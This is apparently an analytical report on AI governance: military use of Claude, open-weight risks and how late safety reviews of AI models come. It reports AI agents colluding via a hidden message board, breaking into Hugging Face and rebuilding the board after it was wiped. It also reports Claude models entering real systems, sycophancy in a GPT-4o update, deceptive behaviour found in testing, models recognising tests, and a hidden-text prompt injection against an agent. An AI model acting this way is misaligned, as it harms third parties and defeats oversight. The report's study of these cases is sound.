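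The two sides still describe the limits differently. On 20 November Michael said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin had found that only the two narrower limits were in dispute.

### Claude in the Maven system

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth ordered a six-month phase-out of Claude. Claude was by then part of the Maven Smart System, which the defence company Palantir operates and the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people familiar with the work, who said officials used Maven to gather satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets.

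The same sources said the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran in late September. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said the delay showed that such tools "are not just plug and play". A deployer with the right to stop using a model may still need months to replace it.

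Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the Iran war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

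The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. That is plausible, since Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. He also said that a human makes the final decision, which is harder to assess without knowing how long officials spent on each target. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though many people would have shared the work and may have reviewed some targets in advance.

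Anthropic's two limits would probably not have prevented this use of Claude, because a model that suggests targets for a person to approve is not conducting autonomous warfare. So even Anthropic, the supplier with the stricter terms, had left these decisions to the Pentagon.

### Should governments or suppliers set the limits?

The case for government control is that governments are accountable. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the armed forces, but the public did not elect Amodei and cannot dismiss him. Suppliers might also set conflicting rules, or change them during a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when it depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

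Suppliers can answer that they know where their models fail. If a manufacturer thinks its drone software can't reliably distinguish a soldier from a farmer, a law permitting autonomous weapons does not make the software more reliable. Restricting a model to lawful uses is also a weak limit when the law is older than the technology, and the officials who want to use the model are often the first to interpret that law.

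Neither argument requires one side to control the other. An elected government can decide what its armed forces may do, and a company can decide what it will sell them. The Pentagon had other suppliers and has since signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI, which also shows how little one company's refusal can achieve. Anthropic could keep Claude out of a use it thought dangerous, but only Congress could rule out that use for every model the Pentagon buys.

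### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up even the limited control that Anthropic had over Claude Gov. It can attach a licence, but it can't see who breaks the terms. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on Meta's Llama model. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the army's use was unauthorised, but it couldn't switch the tool off.

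Users can also remove safeguards. *BadLlama* (2023) describes how Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A publisher can release a safer version later, but users don't have to install it.

Developers cannot take back a published model once people have downloaded it, because each download is a complete, working copy. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2, then took it down because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported that users had already copied the model and posted it elsewhere.

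The June 2026 recall of Fable 5 worked because customers could reach the model only through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the Commerce Department's letter three days later could have forced the company to take down the download page, but people abroad would have kept their copies. The eventual fix, a separate classifier, would also have failed, because anyone running their own copy could have left it out.

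Governments could still press websites and cloud companies to stop offering a published model. This would deter casual users, many of whom lack the hardware to run a large model themselves. It would do little to stop a criminal group or a foreign army that already had the file.

The same permanence also helps honest deployers. Legion LegalTech, which lost Fable 5 overnight, could have kept its platform running on an open model that no supplier or government could withdraw. But the company would have had to watch for misuse and fix flaws itself, which the developer would otherwise do.

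## How often review comes after release

The complaint that ethical review comes too late can mean several things. A company might release a model before anyone has begun to review it, or before a review that began on time is finished. It might also complete a careful review that never looks at the harm in question. This last failure is easy to miss if you only compare the dates of review and release. For example, a company might finish its bioweapons tests a month before launch without anyone checking how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers.

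Outsiders also see reports more often than the reviews themselves, and a late report may describe tests that the company ran on time. Most available figures measure what companies disclose, so they can rarely show that a review never happened.

### What the indexes measure

In July 2026 a panel of seven outside experts graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Institute staff had gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. No company scored above C+ overall, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

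The grades give little information about timing, but one survey question asked whether outside safety tests had finished before or after the model went into broad use inside the company. OpenAI answered "after" for GPT-5.5, and Meta answered "before" for Muse Spark. The index records no answer from the other seven companies. Two answers are too few to establish a rate, and the institute says it has to assume that companies' official statements are true.

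*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford University, scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored some companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Adding new companies doesn't account for that drop, so either Meta disclosed less or the stricter indicators exposed gaps that the old ones had missed.

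Agents need their own review, in addition to any tests of the underlying model. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, and 135 of the 240 fields were empty. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had any published safety evaluation of the agent.

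Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, and only four gave substantial replies. Where a field is empty, the company may have run a test without publishing it. In at least one case, though, the known review came from outsiders after launch. The researchers found no published safety evaluation of Comet, Perplexity's web-browsing agent, which acts with very little supervision. In 2025 security researchers showed that text hidden on a malicious web page could give Comet commands.

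*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct comparison of reviews before and after release. It covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 later evaluations, mostly by independent researchers. Each was scored on how much detail it gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 for nothing to 3 for a full account. Developers averaged 0.72 and outsiders 2.62.

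That gap is very large, but the method exaggerates it. The team found most of the outside evaluations by searching for peer-reviewed papers on these seven subjects, and a paper about bias will cover bias in more detail than a general launch document. The developers' low score is more informative than the gap. Their reports at release averaged less than 1 point per subject, and even a vague mention would have scored 1.

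### How many days outside testers get

None of these indexes compares release dates with the dates of safety reports. The best evidence on timing is the number of days companies give outside testers. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with some help from an AI model and spot checks by hand.

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time for testing |
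|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
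| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's Code of Practice says that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most large-scale risks. No tester in the table spent that long. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it received exactly 20 business days before launch, but its work took three weeks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind likewise each told the Future of Life Institute, in response to its survey, that the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester of their current flagship model was between two and three weeks.

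The list omits companies that publish no figure, and these may have given testers more time or none at all. Testers may also use less time than they are allowed, by starting late or stopping early. Still, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reached the same general conclusion in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, that outside testers get days rather than weeks.

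Testers can run existing tests in a few days, but they need longer to design a new one for an unfamiliar behaviour, find out that it doesn't work and run it again. Hurried testers are therefore more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Apollo Research had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version 12 days before launch and a second two days later. It expected that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop and declined to give any formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one.

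The company also needs time to read the results. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before OpenAI launched it, and sent preliminary findings on GPT-5 six days before its launch. If METR had found something serious, OpenAI would have had less than a week to understand the problem, fix it and test the fix, or it would have had to postpone the launch. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, therefore asks companies to state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before deployment.

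### Dated cases

The table below includes cases in which review came before release and cases in which it came late. All of them have a dated record, which most releases lack, so the share of late reviews in the table can't be used as an estimate for the whole industry.

| Case | Release | What the reviewers did | Was the review late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Outside experts tested it from early March to late June; OpenAI published its safety report on 8 August | Yes, it finished after release |
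| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Google tested it, but published no model card until mid-April | The report was late |
| GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | OpenAI tested it, but not for flattery | Yes, it never covered the harm |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR began on 10 July and reported on 1 August | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | The UK institute had three working days; Apollo gave no assessment | Partly, because one outside review never finished |
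| Mythos Preview | April 2026, to partners only | Anthropic found its hacking abilities and restricted it | No |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Outside tests finished after staff were widely using it | Yes, for internal use |
| Muse Spark | By June 2026 | Outside tests finished before broad internal use | No |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No release | Engineers saw odd traffic in May 2026 and understood it in July | Yes, and no release review was due |
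| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026 | OpenAI's tests found deceptive behaviour, and it cancelled the launch | No |

Google's case shows why the dates of a report and a review should be recorded separately. In 2023, the company promised the White House that it would publish a safety report with every major new model. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, and Fortune (2025) found on 9 April that the report, known as a model card, was still missing. Google replied to critics that it had tested the model and regarded the release as experimental, but by then anyone with a free account could use it.

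Google published a short model card for its Gemini 2.5 model in the middle of April and a longer one later. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reported that the longer card had 17 pages, with half a page on outside evaluations. Google had delayed the full technical report until the whole Gemini 2.5 series was generally available. If Google's account is right, it tested the model before release and only the documentation was late. But businesses that adopted the model in its first weeks had to trust Google about the testing.

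On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. It praised bad ideas, encouraged people's anger and agreed with their doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company explained in May that its automated tests had looked good and that people in a small trial had liked the new version, although a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because it had no test for flattery, and so no measurement to weigh against the good results.

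Going by the dates, this review came before release, and it was fairly thorough. But the trial measured whether users liked the model, and people often like being flattered, so the results were misleading. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a launch.

The update also changed a model already in use, and much of the review in this field concerns new models. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked whether outsiders can tell that the model they are using is the one the company tested. They scored nine companies on 29 questions about versions, change logs and safety documents. Seven of the nine published safety results with numbers, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that those results described the model they were using. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times.

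One author did all the scoring and the other audited the evidence, using only public information. They found that an early review can go out of date without anyone outside the company noticing, but they didn't show that companies often make dangerous changes in secret. Google DeepMind gave a mild example when it told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final tests and the release. The model card did not include these changes.

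### Harm before any release

The break-in at Hugging Face began during OpenAI's internal training and testing, so any release review would have come too late to prevent it. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through a message board, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the break-in. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI wiped the board, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

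A company can monitor its models and still review an incident two months late. OpenAI's engineers saw the first signs in May but didn't understand them until July. Anthropic reviewed roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests only after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems.

The outside investigation came even later. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The paper also notes that most outside evaluations have not included access to a company's live internal systems. An evaluator who had tested only OpenAI's model might have learned that it was good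 at hacking, but not that it was already hacking.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues had pointed to this gap more than a year earlier. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), they wrote that the governance of internal deployment "appears absent", although companies would use the most capable systems internally first. They read more than 20 laws and bills from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover internal use. Regulators could arguably have acted on that reading, but that doesn't mean anyone was checking how companies used their systems internally.

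The gap has since narrowed. California now requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and OpenAI has added a review before staff get a model. But OpenAI had already described an earlier precaution, a system that monitored its staff's coding agents for misbehaviour, in its answers for the *AI Safety Index*, for which the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. By that date, engineers had already seen some of the traffic from the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were in training and evaluation runs.

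### Which harms companies test for first

#### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

At the leading American companies, review for these dangers mostly comes before release. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had outsiders test it for biological and hacking abilities and for signs that it would deceive its developers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also had outsiders test for some or all of these dangers before release.

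The reviews begin in time, but they are short and can miss flaws, such as the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. The Future of Life Institute's panel also noted that no company had run a controlled trial to measure how much its current flagship model helps people do something dangerous. Anthropic had run such a trial on an earlier model.

There is very little public information about outside testing at companies other than those four. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests. The index found no account of any at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Some of these companies may have tested privately, and the Chinese ones have to pass their government's content tests. But outsiders can't confirm that anyone independent checked their models for dangerous abilities before release.

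Whether review for loss of control comes late depends on which date one counts from. Companies usually test for it before release, but the Hugging Face agents escaped before OpenAI had offered the model they ran on to anyone, so the review was late for the people harmed by the escape.

#### Manipulation

Companies disagree about whether to check for manipulation before release. Before releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind relied on a study in which people talked to a model that might try to change their beliefs. On one measure, the odds of a change were up to 3.6 times those in a comparison group without AI, which was still below Google's threshold for further action. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could run campaigns to discourage voting or deepen political divisions. The index found no manipulation tests in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, which fits the company's view that monitoring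 after release works better.

For manipulation, the claim is true of some companies but not others. Google's study also shows that a company can measure at least some effects on people before a launch.

#### Discrimination

Developers test for bias, but they now report less about it. Reuel and colleagues gave Meta full marks for its reporting on bias with Llama 1 and Llama 2 in 2023, but one out of three for Llama 4 in 2025. Google's reports also became less detailed. The average score varies considerably from quarter to quarter. It recovered somewhat in the third quarter of 2025, but that quarter's average is based on only 11 models.

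Much of the detailed evidence now comes from outsiders testing models that are already on sale. Their tests also have faults. Stanford's safety benchmark gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of zero on questions that can lead a model to rely on a social stereotype. The benchmark accepts only answers that match exactly, so the score may reflect how Gemini phrased its answers more than any prejudice.

A benchmark also can't replace an employer's own test of how a model treats its applicants. The claim that review comes after release is therefore partly true of discrimination. Developers often check for crude bias before release, but fuller examination of a model and what it does in a particular job usually comes later.

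#### Companionship and children

The claim that review comes after release is strongest for harms to chatbot users. The *AI Safety Index* describes no outside test of what happens to people who use a chatbot for company. The institute that publishes the index admits that its measures of current harm, which rely on benchmarks, probably understate the problem because they do not capture self-harm, psychosis linked to AI, or the loss of people's ability to think for themselves.

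Families and courts have done much of the reviewing instead, sometimes only after a death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They say that ChatGPT encouraged him and that the company had weakened its safeguards over time. OpenAI denies responsibility.

In October 2025, OpenAI said it would bring part of this review forward by adding emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard tests for future models. This is progress, but these tests, like China's, assess how a model replies and can miss harm that builds up over months.

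#### Work

Nobody can observe how a model affects hiring until employers have used it, so some delay is unavoidable. A company could still publish a forecast at launch and later compare it with what happened. None of the index's 37 indicators concerns jobs, and Reuel and colleagues left employment effects out of their study because they depend on how people use a model.

The same excuse does not apply to the work of people who label training data and sort through disturbing material to make a model safer. Much of this work is finished before the model is released, and often only the developer knows who did it and on what terms. Only about 12% of the developers' reports mentioned this work, and outsiders had published almost nothing about it either.

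## Why review tends to follow release

Companies usually test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, but they tend to learn how it affects lonely teenagers only after teenagers have started using it. Delays like this have five common explanations: nobody can foresee some effects before a product is in use, developers know more than reviewers, competitors gain when a developer waits, reviewers lack staff and time, and the law usually acts on harm that has already happened. Each explains some of the delay, but companies also miss harms that they had the knowledge and money to look for.

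### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about the harm and are able to change the technology. Both are rarely true at once. While a technology is new, people can control it but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

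Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time these problems were obvious, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that knowledge of such problems comes late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects become clear only as people deploy it, expand it and build it into social and economic life.

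How well the dilemma fits an AI model depends on where the model runs. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone three days after launch, so control was still easy in the technical sense. But the Pentagon needed more than seven months to stop using Claude, because it had built the model into its systems. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the model that day, when it knows least about how people will use it, so any review that might change the decision has to come before publication.

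Collingridge favoured decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they turn out to be wrong. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he distrusted projects that took years to build, came in large units, needed a lot of capital and relied on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. In frontier AI, a company can withdraw a chatbot's new voice in an afternoon, but it can't easily get out of the contracts for the data centres that run it.

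Croy points out that a developer following this advice can't decide how much to spend on monitoring a technology and keeping it easy to change without some idea of what might go wrong. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have budgeted for measuring it. Croy also thinks that people usually know more than Collingridge allowed. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but forecasters could say much more about its effects than anyone could have said about the car in 1908.

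A new chatbot in 2026 is closer to Croy's electric car, because companies have years of experience with earlier chatbots. OpenAI has started to use that experience to predict how new models will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue that most tests before release reveal little about how often a model will misbehave in use. The tests cover too few situations, don't resemble ordinary use, and are easy for a model to recognise as tests. Their method takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply.

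In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* that it had begun using the method alongside its other checks. In trials with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted the direction of error trends 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. That is useful, but a company can know that a fault will become more common without knowing how common it will be. The method also needs conversations with an earlier model, so someone has to release that model first. And because it replays old conversations one reply at a time, it can't show how a teenager would answer the new model, or how the teenager would be doing six months later.

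Collingridge's dilemma explains well why companies learn late about slow social effects, but it doesn't excuse a company for skipping a check it could have run before launch. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. It could have counted how often the model praised bad ideas, which didn't require predicting how society would change.

### What developers know that reviewers don't

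A developer has the training records, the test results and the staff who built the model, while an outside reviewer has to ask for access to them. The economist Steven Shavell studied the effects of this kind of imbalance in two papers on accidents, written long before modern AI.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that each company decides how much to spend on care, and that only the company knows how much harm it could do. The regulator knows the average for the industry, so it has to set one standard for everybody. The best single standard suits a company of average risk, but it makes safer companies spend too much and lets more dangerous ones spend too little. If companies are instead liable for any harm they cause, each can fit its precautions to its own risk, provided that it really does have to pay.

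The same difficulty arises with a fixed testing period for AI models. Twenty business days might be far too long for a small update that corrects spelling, and too short for a model with abilities nobody has seen before. The developer is better placed to tell which kind of release it has.

Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something the companies don't, such as a danger common to all of them. Government testers may have classified intelligence about what foreign hackers are trying to do, and the European Commission receives incident reports from several competing developers. If companies underestimate such a danger, a regulator can compensate by setting a stricter standard.

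Relying on the people who know most has its own risks. Collingridge thought that experts working for large organisations tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and that a field could come to depend on very few of them. Genus and Stirling describe his example of the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Other scientists need to be able to check such findings, but outsiders can't check most findings about a closed AI model without the developer's permission.

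The imbalance explains why outside reviewers often start late, since they have to wait for access. But developers can choose to reduce it, as Anthropic did when it gave METR's staff company computers. The imbalance also doesn't explain why a developer's own review misses something, as when OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that flattered users despite knowing more about the model than anyone else.

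### Racing with competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects caution. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

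A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a competitor's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. The paper looks for the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses

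*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. A higher μ means more, because skill then matters more to the result and a team gains less by cutting corners.

With μ set at 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
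|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These numbers show whether each factor raises or lowers risk, but they aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure the enmity between two AI companies on this scale. Surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know more about capability. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by gambling, and a leader that sees a competitor close behind drops some of its precautions to stay ahead.

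This gives some support to Anthropic's argument for removing details from METR's report on the pace of its research. However, the model covers only information about capability. It leaves out the effect of companies publishing their safety tests, which might reassure a competitor that it can be careful without falling behind.

The model also has only one race, with one winner and one decision about safety. Real companies release AI systems every few weeks, and their customers can switch back. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and was still able to court investors within weeks. The model fits a race to build a far more powerful system better than it fits an ordinary product launch, where a month's delay usually sets a company back by only a month.

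There is good evidence that companies feel competitive pressure. Several safety frameworks allow a company to loosen its requirements if a competitor has released something equally dangerous. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow only itself, so one that paused alone could fall behind the leading developers without making the world any safer. They note that Dario Amodei, who called for a slower pace, thinks democracies can slow down only so far because they feel they must stay ahead of China.

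A company that delays a release loses sales in the meantime, and the delay can also hold up its next model, even without pressure from investors. *Pacing our model development*, in OpenAI's newsletter, describes a "flywheel" in which better models bring in users and revenue, and the revenue pays for the computing power to build the next model.

Competition convincingly explains short reviews, but it can't fully explain why companies leave some harms out. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for manipulation before release, while OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 included no such tests. The two companies compete for many of the same customers, so Google evidently made time for a review that OpenAI preferred to postpone.

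### Too few reviewers, or too little time?

The European Commission's evaluation unit is small, which may help explain why the Commission was still sending questions to OpenAI and Anthropic months after the incidents it was asking about.

Staff shortages explain less about the tests outsiders run before a launch. Britain's AI Security Institute is well staffed, but it had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. More people could have run more tests in those three days, but they would still have needed time to design new ones and interpret the results. Adding researchers also can't shorten a study that follows a teenager's conversations over six months.

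Companies set most release timetables. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between AI systems that nobody understands and those that companies build faster than anyone can check. Better science might help with the first kind, but they regard the speed as a choice, because checking takes time "and time is what the race does not allow".

Money doesn't necessarily solve the problem inside a company either. OpenAI could afford to hire as many reviewers as it wanted, yet the company took about two months to understand the traffic from the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If AI speeds up model building more than checking, reviewers will fall further behind even with more staff.

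### Why the law waits for harm

A legislature can make companies pay for the harm they cause, or it can make them meet a standard before they start. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, names four conditions that decide which works better:

- **Knowledge.** If companies know more about the risk than the authorities do, there is more reason to let them choose their own precautions and hold them liable.
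- **Ability to pay.** If a company could do more harm than it can pay for, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak, and prior rules become more useful.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** If victims can't trace the harm to its source, or each suffers too little to sue, companies again have too little reason to take care.
- **Administrative cost.** Regulators have to check companies that never harm anyone, while courts deal only with the cases that reach them.

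Suppose a company worth $10 billion could cause $100 billion of damage, and victims have a 50% chance of being able to sue. In Shavell's model, the company multiplies the chance of a lawsuit by the most it could pay, so it expects an accident to cost it $5 billion and ignores the other $95 billion of damage when deciding how careful to be.

Frontier AI meets some of Shavell's conditions for relying on liability and some for prior regulation. Developers know their models best, which favours liability. Anthropic, which investors valued at about $2 trillion in November 2026, could pay for most ordinary harm, but no company could pay for a pandemic that its model helped someone to start. A developer could afford damages for loneliness, but a teenager who has drifted away from friends over a year would find it very hard to prove that a chatbot was the cause. Shavell had the same concern about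 pollution and other health risks, where the harm is spread over many people and hard to trace.

In his model, using liability and regulation together is usually best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without lawsuits, because the threat of being sued pushes the riskier companies to do more than the minimum. Regulation alone is enough when lawsuits hardly influence anyone. Liability alone is best only if victims always sue and companies can always pay.

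Legislators have practical reasons for leaving much of the review to courts. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell shows that a negligence rule, under which a company pays if it was careless, is cheaper to enforce because courts examine the company's conduct only after harm occurs. The savings let courts examine that conduct more closely than a regulator would. The disadvantage is that the examination comes late. In its case against OpenAI, California is looking closely at how the company tested its models, but only after the break-in.

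Companies may also benefit from earlier rules. Courts make mistakes, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from doing useful things. If the authorities assess a product's risk beforehand and set a standard, a company that meets it could face lower penalties or, in some cases, no lawsuit at all. But if the standard tests only for weapons risks, this protection could leave the families of harmed teenagers worse off.

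Even though lawsuits come after harm, a company that expected to pay for all the harm its system caused would have good reason to look for problems before release. It has less reason to look if it expects to avoid paying for some of that harm. Governments can also require earlier review, as China does by requiring clearance before a chatbot opens to the public, so the delay in American law reflects a political choice as well as the cost of enforcement.

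### How quickly should society adopt a risky technology?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back, and the damage will be greater if the technology has become more capable. Each year without a disaster makes society a little more confident that none is coming.

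Under these assumptions, society should start with the sectors where the technology could do the least damage and expand slowly, speeding up only once it is fairly sure the technology is safe. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance of an eventual disaster, which would take 20 years to occur on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one would have fallen to about 8%. Full adoption would take about 40 years if the new technology improved 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improved 1.8 points faster.

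In this model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage if it goes wrong, and because a short delay loses only a small part of the future benefits when they are very large. But if the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies move too quickly because they count only the damage that falls on them. They may also start with the wrong uses of AI. The paper gives the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy.

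The paper's conclusions depend on its assumptions, and it describes the true values as extremely uncertain, so 40 years isn't a recommended timetable. One especially important assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether everybody uses the technology or nobody does.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. In his model, people discover harm by using AI, and they discover it sooner the more they use it. He calls this learning by doing, as opposed to "lab learning". The model has two periods, and what people learn in the first can change what they do in the second.

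Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. If it turns out to be harmful, it also does damage of 3 in each period, and people value the second period at 90% of the first. Without any learning, they should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 33%. If full use in the first period would reveal the harm and they could then stop, full adoption is justified in Gans's model at any chance up to about 49%, because finding out is worth an expected loss at first. If they could never go back, immediate full adoption is justified only up to about 21%.

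Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for drugs, medical treatments and building materials, but less well where AI changes how people behave. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but have much wider effects once millions of people use it, and the same is probably true of a companion chatbot. But his model assumes that widespread use reliably reveals the harm and that somebody then acts on it. One chatbot's flattery was obvious within days, but it could take years to notice that teenagers had become lonelier, and longer to agree on why.

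### A worked example

A company can use the same reasoning to decide whether to delay one model for a review. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Benefit of having the model in use for a week | 10 |
| *d* | Weeks of delay | 4 |
| *q* | Chance that the model has a serious flaw | 0.05 |
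| *c* | Chance that the review catches the flaw | 0.6 |
| *h* | Harm the flaw would do each week | 50 |
| *L* | Weeks before anyone discovered the flaw in use | 8 |
| *I* | Harm that nobody could undo | 1,000 |

The review is worth the delay if

*b* × *d* < *q* × *c* × (*h* × *L* + *I*).

The delay causes a loss of 10 × 4 = 40. Without the review, a flaw would do 50 × 8 = 400 of harm before anyone noticed, plus 1,000 of irreversible harm, for a total of 1,400. The chance that the flaw exists and the review catches it is 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%. The expected gain from the review is therefore 0.03 × 1,400 = 42, which is slightly more than the loss of 40, so the review is just worth doing.

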